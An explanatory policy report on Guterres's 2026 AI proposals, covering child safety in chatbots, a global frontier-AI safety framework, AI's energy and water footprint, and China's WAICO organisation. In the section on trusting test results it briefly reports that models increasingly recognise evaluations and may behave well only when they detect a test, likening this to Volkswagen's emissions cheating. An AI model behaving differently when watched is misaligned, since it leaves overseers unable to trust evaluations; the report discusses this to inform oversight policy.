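- No company should let its AI generate sexual images of children, and every company must detect, report and remove such images.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

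The pledge has a firm basis in law almost everywhere. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children from abuse and sexual exploitation and gives them a right to be heard. In 2021, the committee that monitors the treaty said governments should require companies to check how their digital products affect children's rights. The absence of the United States is a large gap because many of the most popular chatbots are American.

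France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition on children's rights and AI four days after the speech. It includes 18 countries and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). Its members promised to let children's views shape how AI is built, and UN News (2026) reports that they regard this as a legal obligation. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* reports that more than 100 organisations and experts wanted governments to go further and make safety testing mandatory.

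Guterres compared AI with medicines and toys. Toy inspectors have simple tests. For example, if part of a toddler's toy fits inside a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, it is a choking hazard. Medicine is a closer comparison. A medicine is "proven safe" when a regulator has judged that its benefits outweigh its harms for a particular illness, dose and age group. But a chatbot has no single use to assess, because children use the same one for homework, companionship and questions they would not ask a parent.

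Testers also need very large samples to rule out rare failures. If they hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and see no dangerous answer, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If children have a million conversations with it a day, they could still get nearly 1,000 dangerous answers. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million conversations without a failure, and children's real conversations would have to resemble the test ones.

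A usable rule would therefore need to specify an age group, a maximum rate for each kind of failure, and monitoring after release. Guterres specified none of these. His rule on distress is easier to apply, because a tester can pose as a child in crisis and see whether the chatbot stops and offers the child a person to talk to.

### From New York to Bridgetown

Guterres made the safety proposal more specific at a press conference on 16 September. He noted that some people building AI were calling for a pause. But he said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals, who cannot easily check that it has stopped. Guterres wanted countries to agree instead on when powerful systems need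 stronger safeguards.

In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, Guterres asked countries to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight, and to create the conditions for "responsible pacing". Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, also quotes him as saying that the leading countries "must share information on emerging safety risks" and cooperate on testing. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI in the same debate.

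Norway and Finland asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and call countries together when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission as the first signatories, but not the United States or China. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed.

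France launched the Paris Call on 9 November. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first ten companies to sign, but Google and Meta were not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut models down. The text sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

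The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. At the close, Guterres asked countries to begin discussing the framework, and Xinhua reports that he wanted it developed within a year. According to allAfrica, the framework would give countries the same safety measures, testing methods and standards, and set minimum rules on transparency. It would also have independent bodies evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and provide help to countries that could not implement these measures alone.

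To limit expectations, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told reporters beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. That makes it easier to accept. A health ministry in Barbados, for example, could adopt the shared terms and testing methods without anyone's permission. But independent oversight of a frontier model requires someone to give the overseers access, and Guterres did not say who the overseers would be or what would happen if a company refused.

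Other speakers suggested setting conditions on market access. In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. Mottley wanted to make sales conditional on a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off a company's models in an emergency. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is too small a market to get such terms alone. The EU could demand them, and smaller countries might benefit if companies then offered the same terms everywhere. A kill switch would do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

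The summit had no negotiated outcome, but participants proposed regional pools of chips, which could help with testing as well as with building AI. Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 would cost about $18,000 a week at the rate assumed in the Lesotho example, and a dozen Caribbean countries could take turns using one set. Extra chips would help less with testing closed models, because testers mainly need the developer's permission.

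### Can governments trust the results?

Tests go out of date quickly. At the pace of progress the Scientific Panel estimated, a task that no model could do when negotiations began might be easy for most models by the end of the year Guterres allowed for developing the framework. Developers can also train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, but if testers keep the questions secret, other countries cannot check them. Governments would do better to agree on how to choose and replace tests than to write a fixed list into the framework.

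Models can also recognise tests, and the International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that this had become more common. A good result may therefore only show how a model behaves when it detects a test. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

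European regulators responded to the emissions scandal by measuring cars on the road. The AI equivalent would be monitoring models in everyday use. Participants in the July discussion generally agreed that evaluators need more data from real use, and several wanted continuous assessment. Companies hold most of that data, and some of it is customers' private conversations.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem for a global system. A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a bank could help the next attacker, and a government may prefer to keep a useful hacking technique for its own spies. Governments could share only part of a result, such as how serious the problem is, which kinds of system it affects and whether a fix exists. Participants in July suggested a similar approach for companies, which would make some information public and share some only with evaluators.

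The United States and China would still have to trust whoever saw the confidential part, and it is hard to name an evaluator that both would accept. The July participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive in September unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which companies in both countries publish.

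## Can AI companies disclose their environmental footprint and run on renewables by 2030?

AI companies could disclose most of their footprint within a year or two, since they or their landlords already meter the electricity and water. The largest could also buy enough renewable power by 2030 to match their annual electricity use, and some report that they already do. Running on renewables every hour of the day is much harder, and few data centres are likely to manage it by then.

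In Shanghai, Guterres asked AI companies to disclose their "full" environmental footprint and run on renewables by 2030, and he asked governments to plan for the clean power. He did not define a "full" footprint or say how a company should show that renewables power its systems.

On 22 July 2025, a year before the Shanghai speech, Guterres asked every major technology firm to run all its data centres on "100% renewables by 2030" and to use cooling water sustainably, according to the United Nations' *A Moment of Opportunity* (2025). He added the call for disclosure at London Climate Action Week in June 2026, according to Johnson's *Climate crisis*. In Shanghai he left out the "100%", probably for brevity.

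### What a full footprint includes

A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Some of that goes into training models and the rest into running them for users, so a company that publishes only the energy used per answer leaves out the training.

The chips turn nearly all this electricity into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. Google's figures for its Gemini chatbot imply a rate of about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the example data centre would use about 950 million litres a year, as much as roughly 17,000 people use at home at 150 litres a day each. Closed cooling systems evaporate far less water but often need more electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants also use water for cooling, so a full count has to include water used far from the data centre.

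Estimates of data centres' water use differ widely depending on which water they include. Guterres said in London that the water use of AI data centres could, by 2030, equal a year's basic needs for everyone in sub-Saharan Africa, or 1.3 billion people. At 20 litres a person a day, a common minimum, that is 9.5 trillion litres. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimated in 2025 that all data centres would consume about 1.2 trillion litres in 2030, including water for power generation and chip-making. Guterres's comparison implies a much broader count, perhaps including evaporation from hydropower reservoirs or river water that power stations withdraw and return.

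A data center's land footprint includes its site and, in a full count, the land used to generate its power. A full environmental footprint also includes manufacturing the chips, servers, steel and concrete. As electricity gets cleaner, manufacturing makes up a larger share of the remaining footprint.

### What companies publish

The best-known figures for the footprint of a single query date from summer 2025. Google published a technical paper on Gemini, and the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of one of its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave figures for ChatGPT in a blog post without explaining the method behind them.

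| Company | What it measured | Electricity | Water | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The median text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.26 ml | 0.03 g |
| OpenAI | An "average" query | 0.34 watt-hours | About 0.3 ml | Not given |
| Mistral | An answer of 400 tokens | Not given | 45 ml | 1.14 g |

Mistral's water figure is over 170 times Google's, but the two are not directly comparable. Google counted the water its own data centres use for cooling, while Mistral's study also covered water used elsewhere, such as in generating electricity. Google lowers its carbon figure to account for the clean power it buys. At a world average of roughly 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating 0.24 watt-hours would emit about 0.11 grams, more than three times what Google reported. Google's figures also exclude model training.

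A short text answer is also among the least energy-intensive uses of AI. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, reports that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. It also reports that the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, so a figure from 2025 may already be badly out of date.

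Annual reports avoid the problem of choosing a typical query, but they combine AI's electricity use with that of other services. Google's data centres used 30.8 terawatt-hours (30,800 gigawatt-hours) in 2024, including electricity for Search, YouTube and cloud customers' work. Because OpenAI and Anthropic use rented hardware, much of their electricity use is counted in other companies' totals, if it is reported at all.

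Chinese companies' reports have a similar gap. Tang's *4 trends to better understand China's data centers and their electricity demand* describes a Greenpeace East Asia study of 25 Chinese technology companies. Many were increasing the amount and share of renewable power they used, but the companies usually reported energy for the whole company and not for data centres separately, and some disclosed very little.

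A disclosure that allowed comparison between companies would list each data centre's electricity use, its water use on and off site, and the share of its work that is AI, with training and use reported separately. This needs no new science, but companies have a commercial reason to resist, because rivals can get a good idea from electricity use of how much compute a developer has and how large its training runs are. Publishing only yearly totals, after a delay of some months, would reduce that problem.

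### How much electricity, and from what?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose faster, by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to the energy trade site Enlit. That implies about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, or a third of the total.

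These forecasts may change. The agency's World Energy Outlook 2026 stresses the "profound uncertainty" caused by the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Carbon Brief article *IEA* (Evans, 2026). Interruptions to oil and gas supplies could affect how many new data centres get built and which fuels power them.

The IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, from April 2025, estimates which plants physically supply data centres, whatever renewable contracts their owners hold:

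| | Renewables | Coal | Gas | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 27% | About 30% | 26% | 15% |
| United States | 24% | About 15% | Over 40% | About 20% |
| China | Nearly 20% | Nearly 70% | A few per cent | Nearly 10% |

China's data centres depend heavily on coal partly because most of them are in the east, far from the country's best sun and wind. China's data centres get a smaller share of their electricity from renewables than those in the United States, although Guterres held China up as an example.

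The IEA expected renewable generation for data centres to grow by 22% a year until 2030. Starting from 27% of 460 terawatt-hours in 2024, that gives about 410 terawatt-hours in 2030, or roughly 40% of the electricity data centres would use. The agency's central forecast is therefore less than half of Guterres's target.

### What "powered by renewables" can mean

Suppose the owner of the 100-megawatt data centre wants to run it on solar power. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their maximum output over a year. The owner therefore signs contracts for 400 megawatts of panels, which generate 876 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as the data centre uses. Under yearly matching, the owner can report 100% renewable power.

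At noon the panels may produce 400 megawatts. The data centre uses 100, and the rest goes to other customers. At night the panels produce nothing, and the data centre still draws 100 megawatts from whatever plants are running, often gas or coal. If the panels can cover its full demand for ten hours a day, about 42% of its electricity counts as renewable under hour-by-hour matching, and other sources supply the remaining 511 gigawatt-hours a year.

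Yearly matching still does some good, because surplus solar power at noon can replace gas or coal power elsewhere. The benefit shrinks as a grid adds more solar, since more of the surplus then replaces solar power from other producers.

Batteries could cover an ordinary night. Supplying 100 megawatts for 14 hours takes 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost $210 million at an assumed $150 per kilowatt-hour, compared with several billion dollars for an AI data centre of this size, including its chips. Cloudy weeks and short winter days are harder to cover, and the owner would need extra panels, wind power or a backup. The 400 megawatts of panels alone would take up about 8 square kilometres, assuming 2 hectares per megawatt. Meeting Guterres's request on renewables could therefore greatly increase the land footprint he wants companies to disclose.

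Google reports that it has matched its yearly electricity use with renewable purchases since 2017. But when it compared its use with the supply hour by hour in 2024, it counted only 66% as carbon-free, including nuclear power. In October 2025, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the carbon accounting rules most large companies follow, proposed moving to hourly matching. Amazon and Meta have instead favoured crediting companies for the emissions their contracts avoid, wherever the new plants are.

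### Does China require more renewable power every year?

On paper, China is pushing its data centres towards renewable power. Under its July 2024 action plan for data centres, officials are to raise the renewable share of new projects each year. The plan also set two targets for the end of 2025. New data centres in the national computing hubs, the eight regions where the government wants to concentrate them, should get more than 80% of their power from green sources. Nationwide, the renewable share should rise by an average of 10% a year.

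China's nationwide target for renewable power use in data centers is ambiguous. Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024) gives it as growth of "10 percent annually", without specifying whether this means relative growth or percentage points. Renewables supplied just 11% of the sector's power in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026), a Reuters report. From that level, growth of 10% a year would give about 13% by 2025, while 10 percentage points a year would give 31%.

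Guidelines from Chinese ministries went further in March 2025, saying that new data centres in the hubs should have a renewable share above 80%, and that data centres in general should reach at least the national average share by 2030. AsiaOne reports that the authorities now want renewables to supply 80% of the whole sector's power by 2030. Some cities have their own rules. A plan from Beijing's city government aimed for existing data centres to use 20% to 40% green power by 2025, with the highest share for the least efficient. It also introduced higher electricity prices for inefficient centres from 2026.

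Enforcement was weak until very recently. NDRC's *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025), a notice from China's economic planning agency, required provinces only to monitor the new hub data centres in 2025, not to assess their compliance. It also specified no penalties, according to Argus' *China mandates renewable power use for industry* (2025).

China's stricter rules on renewable energy consumption took effect on 1 August 2026, two weeks after Guterres spoke. *China issues renewables consumption rules set to fuel new growth cycle* (Xiao, 2026) lists new data centres among the sectors covered. A company that misses its target has three months to make up the shortfall. After that, it can face a meeting with regulators, public criticism and an entry in the national credit system, according to Mercom India's *China Sets Renewable Energy Consumption Targets for Industries and Provinces*.

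A company can comply by buying green electricity certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour of renewable power generated somewhere in China. Certificates are the only official proof of renewable use, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research group. At the price Argus gave in July 2025, $1.09 per certificate, covering 80% of the example data centre's power would cost about $760,000 a year. If its electricity cost $60 per megawatt-hour, the certificates would add 1.5% to the bill, and the data centre could still draw coal power all night. Certificate prices have since risen as the rules have tightened, according to an expert quoted in Zhang's *China's AI Computing Boom Tests the Limits of Green Power, Experts Say*. Still, cheap certificates provide little reason to build new wind farms.

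Some Chinese projects do change the physical supply. In Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, a China Mobile data centre began taking power directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm in May 2026. A nearby 1.5-gigawatt wind farm is meant to supply power at night. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) reports that the two will meet the local cluster's yearly demand of 2.29 terawatt-hours. That demand averages about 260 megawatts. The farms' combined capacity is nearly eight times as large, but they will generate little power on calm nights.

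China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 supports direct links between renewable plants and data centres, Che and Baptista reported for Reuters. Six days after the Shanghai speech, officials published a plan requiring developers to plan new data centres together with renewable projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). Climate is only one of the motives. China has built more wind and solar than its grid can easily use, and Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) argues that Beijing wants data centres to absorb the surplus.

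Forecasts suggest that coal will remain important to China's data centres. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives projections that they will use 400 to 600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 and emit perhaps 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 330 to 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, which implies that coal would still supply roughly a third to a half of the power.

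Guterres was right that China has such rules, and probably right to name it first. But he called on all governments to copy a system that had barely begun to impose penalties and that accepts certificates in place of directly supplied clean power.

### Europe and the United States

Few other countries have comparable requirements. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law requires large data centres to use 50% renewable electricity from 2024 and 100% from 2027, calculated yearly. Ireland's regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centres must match 80% of their yearly use with additional Irish renewables, which is stricter than letting them buy certificates from existing plants. Neither country raises the share every year, so "several countries" overstates how common such requirements are.

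The EU as a whole has concentrated on disclosure. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use, water use and renewable share every year. The public sees only combined figures, so outsiders cannot use them to compare companies. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy they use, but they have to show this only to regulators, on request.

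No US federal law requires data centres to run on renewables, and most of what American companies disclose about them is either voluntary or required by states. Many American developers are turning to gas because connecting to the grid would take years. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. Gas plants usually run for decades, so a company that opens one in 2029 is unlikely to close it by 2030.

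### Is 2030 feasible?

A rich company can run on renewables by 2030 if it uses yearly matching. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Smaller operators and those in countries with little renewable power to buy would find it harder.

The AI industry as a whole does not look able to run on renewables alone in every hour by 2030. A data centre cannot rely on an average grid for clean power either, since renewables and nuclear together will supply only half of the world's electricity by then, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. David Fishman, a consultant on Chinese energy quoted by Zhang, called clean power in every hour "an incredible challenge", even in China.

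Data centres could use more renewable power if they did more of their work when the sun shines or the wind blows. They can sometimes delay training, but they usually have to answer users' questions right away. Operators also have little reason to leave expensive chips idle. Pei Shanpeng of the Chinese power company SPIC said that owners want to use their chips "as quickly and as intensively as possible", according to AsiaOne. Zhang describes a trial at a large Chinese platform where the electricity team could not persuade its operations colleagues to reschedule computing, because the savings were too small to justify the risk. A researcher at the Chinese grid company State Grid told AsiaOne that making just 15% of demand adjustable would significantly reduce the need to expand the grid over the next three to five years.

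Guterres's insistence on renewables makes his target harder to meet than the climate requires. Nuclear power is low-carbon and runs at night, but it is not renewable, so a data centre that ran entirely on a reactor would emit very little carbon dioxide and still miss the target. He distinguished the two in his 2025 speech, where he said nuclear would be part of the global mix but could not fill gaps in access to electricity. New reactors will not help meet the 2030 date anyway. The IEA reports that data-centre companies have conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, but it expects these reactors to start supplying power only after 2030.

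A target such as carbon-free power in 90% of hours by 2035 would be less memorable, but companies could plausibly meet it and outsiders could check it.

Governments control much of what companies would need to run on renewables by 2030, so the request about energy plans may matter more than it sounds. They decide how quickly a wind farm or data centre gets a grid connection and who pays for new power lines. The IEA suggests offering data centres faster connections if they agree to cut their use when the grid is under strain. It also wants companies to disclose more so that grid planners can forecast demand. In a country with too little electricity, an energy plan also has to prevent data centres from taking clean power that homes and hospitals would otherwise use.

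### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

Guterres said in Shanghai that AI could speed up the energy transition by managing grids, integrating renewables and cutting waste. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of global final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly three times the 1,300 terawatt-hours the agency forecast in 2025 that all data centres would use in 2035.

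The comparison is too favorable to AI, though, because the demand is close to certain and the savings are only possible. The savings depend on factories, building owners and grid operators adopting the tools, and energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Economic growth could also cancel out the savings. If AI makes economies more productive, people will produce and buy more, which the agency estimates could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The upper end of that range is larger than the whole potential saving.

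The energy savings and the energy demand also come largely from different systems. Software that tunes a cement kiln needs far less computing than a frontier model serving a billion people, so a country could get most of the savings without most of the data centres. An AI company that wants credit for energy saved elsewhere should at least publish how much energy its own systems use.

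## Did the UN endorse China's new AI organisation?

Guterres welcomed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but the UN has not formally endorsed it. He attended the signing of its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 and spoke approvingly of it the next day. China's foreign ministry says he also promised the UN's support in a private meeting. The UN's published accounts neither confirm nor deny that promise. UN member states would have to approve any formal tie, and they do not appear to have voted on one.

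### From Xi's initiative to the signing

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi announced in October 2023. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, highlights two of them: countries should respect national sovereignty when they deploy AI, and they should develop AI as a global public good under the UN framework. The initiative also supported talks within that framework on creating an international institution to govern AI, but China has since created one outside the UN.

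Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). At that point it sounded more like a rule-making body. The Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026, Beijing was inviting "all parties" to join (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

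Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in July. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the total as 38 but did not name the newest member, according to Yicai.

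China calls all of these countries founding members, but signing the agreement does not by itself bind them to it. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. One more country still needs to ratify it, unless another signatory has already done so with less publicity.

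Xi was therefore early when he announced in July that WAICO had been established. Guo was still describing preparations to set it up in November. No chairperson or head of the Secretariat appears to have been named, and the Council that elects the chairperson cannot formally meet until the agreement is in force.

### Who has signed

SESEC lists the first 37 signatories by region and counts Russia as part of Asia.

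| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
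| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 or EU country is on the list. India, which itself wants to speak for developing countries on AI, is also absent. So is Thailand, although its prime minister spoke at the same opening ceremony as Guterres. Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but had not signed, even though some commentators have called WAICO a BRICS offshoot.

The list is also politically mixed. Belarus, Iran and Russia are on it, but so are Brazil, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, which hold competitive elections and have good relations with Western governments.

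SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half the world's population and territory. That seems high, since ordinary population figures put their share of the world's people at about 40%. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

### How it would work

According to law professor Konstantinos Magliveras's post about the agreement on internationallaw.blog (2026), WAICO has four purposes: to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to deal with AI's risks together. Like the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, WAICO covers only civilian AI.

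The organisation's most practical function is a platform that matches members' needs with what other members can supply. For example, Lesotho has signed, so its agriculture ministry could use the platform to request engineers to adapt a model to Sesotho, and an institute in Brazil or China could offer them. Members would also coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and work together on open-source AI.

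The organisation has only two permanent organs, a Council of all members that makes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers.

The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of its members are present. Members first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if exactly 26 attended and voted, 18 votes could pass a decision. China would have one vote and no veto.

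The same arithmetic gives the first few members a lot of influence. If WAICO starts with three members, any two can hold a meeting and outvote the third. The Council has yet to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, so China, Russia and one other country could write both before most signatories have ratified. Later members could change those rules, but only by a two-thirds majority or consensus.

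Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of payment and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also take a country's level of development into account. WAICO may earn money from projects and accept donations from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. That condition may be hard to apply to China. If China paid for most of the projects, it would have a large say in what WAICO did without breaking any rule.

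Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve its membership, and a member can leave with a year's notice. SESEC says the Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Campaign groups are not on that list, though the Council could perhaps invite them to its working groups.

### What did Guterres say about it?

Nobody has published a transcript of Guterres's private meetings in Shanghai. Each side chose what to include in its own summary, as governments normally do.

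| Source | What it contains about WAICO | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres's published speech | Half a sentence presenting WAICO as a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative | His public position |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the signing | Guterres attended | That he was willing to be seen there |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, press conference of 17 July | Guterres and three national leaders congratulated the signing | Little about his own words, since it combines four speakers |
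| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on his meeting with Wang Yi | He "spoke highly" of the initiative to set up WAICO, and the UN would support it | What China wanted on record |
| United Nations briefing on the same meeting | Nothing beyond the fact that they met | Neither support nor disagreement |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on his meeting with Xi | Nothing | That China did not report it as a topic |
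| United Nations on the same meeting | Nothing, though AI was discussed | The same |

Neither the UN's account of Guterres's meeting with Xi nor China's much longer one mentions WAICO. China had every reason to report any praise for it, so the two men may not have discussed it, or only briefly. The UN's omission is therefore not clear evidence that it was quietly refusing to endorse WAICO.

The most relevant meeting is Guterres's with Wang Yi, at which, according to China, he promised support. The UN spokesman mentioned the meeting in only one sentence at the 17 July briefing, so there is no detailed UN account to compare with China's.

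China's strongest phrase, "fully endorses", also comes from the account of the Wang meeting. It refers to the "important propositions" in Xi's keynote, "particularly the emphasis on AI for good, inclusiveness and security". The ministry deals with WAICO separately and in weaker words, saying that the UN "stands ready" to support it "in playing an important role". A reader could still stretch "fully endorses" to cover WAICO, because Xi announced it in the same speech.

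Guterres probably did say something of the kind, since guests often say such things to a foreign minister and it fits his public remarks. But a general offer of support commits the UN to very little, and neither side has announced any money, staff or joint project. In the speech, by contrast, he asked for "full support" for the Capacity Network and the Global Fund for AI, which are the UN's own projects.

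Guterres's attendance was probably more useful to China than anything he said. Only governments signed the agreement, but he appears in Chinese reports of the ceremony. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes a photograph of him talking to Wang Yi. A reader of that page alone could easily assume that WAICO was a UN body.

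### Its legal relation to the UN

WAICO is outside the UN system, and Caixin Global also describes it that way. The foreign ministry calls it an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Citing the Charter does not create a legal tie to the UN. NATO's founding treaty also cites it, and NATO is not part of the UN.

An organisation can form a tie with the UN in two common ways. It can negotiate a relationship agreement, as the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons did. The Universal Postal Union, whose payment scale WAICO is borrowing, also has such an agreement and is a full UN agency. Alternatively, the General Assembly can make the organisation an observer, which lets it attend and speak but not vote. Both routes need the Assembly's approval. Guterres could recommend either one, but his attendance at a ceremony does not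 create a tie.

WAICO's members will also have to register the agreement with the UN once it takes effect. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires this of every treaty a UN member makes, so registration will not signify UN approval.

China says WAICO will help the UN. One of WAICO's official functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC lists carrying out the Global Digital Compact among its priorities. Wang Yi told Guterres that WAICO was meant to support the UN in its "primary role" on AI.

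WAICO and the UN's Capacity Network could easily end up competing, though, because both are supposed to train people and connect countries that need help with those that can give it. Of the 12 countries whose institutions signed the network's cooperation framework in Geneva, eight have also signed the WAICO agreement: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal and Vietnam. A small ministry may have time for only one, and would sensibly choose the one with money. WAICO could show that it means to support the UN by paying for some of the network's courses, or referring its members' requests to the network when the network can meet them.

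Magliveras thinks that WAICO could gain influence over the UN because the UN is producing no binding rules on AI. If WAICO adopted some, he suggests, the Global Dialogue could hardly leave it out, and the Scientific Panel could hardly ignore its work when drafting a legal text. The point about the Dialogue is plausible. But the Assembly told the Panel not to recommend policy, so the Panel would need a new mandate before it could draft a legal text. And the functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO are coordinating rules and building consensus, so it seems unlikely to adopt binding rules soon.

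### A parallel institution, or a container for old projects?

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as one of several institutions that Beijing is building alongside existing ones. In the collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, he argues that China's "true multilateralism" rests on "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state decides how to run its own digital space. He says that in practice this means deferring to state control of information and treating authoritarian technology as a legitimate alternative to rights-based systems.

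Caster thinks WAICO could succeed without replacing the UN. Members could get used to China's approach there and then argue for it in more influential places. He points out that China already prefers UN processes that governments control, such as parts of the Global Digital Compact, to those in which companies and campaigners also take part, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

What is known of the agreement gives this some support. SESEC says WAICO respects "national sovereignty and civilizational diversity", and neither its summary nor Magliveras's mentions human rights. SESEC also describes WAICO as the companion of a World Data Organization in Beijing, which fits the pattern of parallel institutions. But Brazil and South Africa have their own courts, press and data protection laws, and joining WAICO would not require them to give up any of these. Caster himself calls China's bid for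 leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

Veronika Blablová of CEIAS sees WAICO mostly as a framework for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and suggests it may be a mistake to treat it mainly as a body for setting norms. She expects it to give China more partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN and more openings for Chinese AI. Chinese norms could then spread with the models and data centres, without anyone having to formally adopt them.

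The standing group of 38 countries would not be decisive in the General Assembly, because it includes only about a fifth of the UN's members. If all 193 members voted on a question that needed a two-thirds majority, blocking it would take 65 votes. China can already work with the much larger Group of 77, but WAICO would add a permanent staff and regular meetings on AI alone, where officials could agree on positions in advance.

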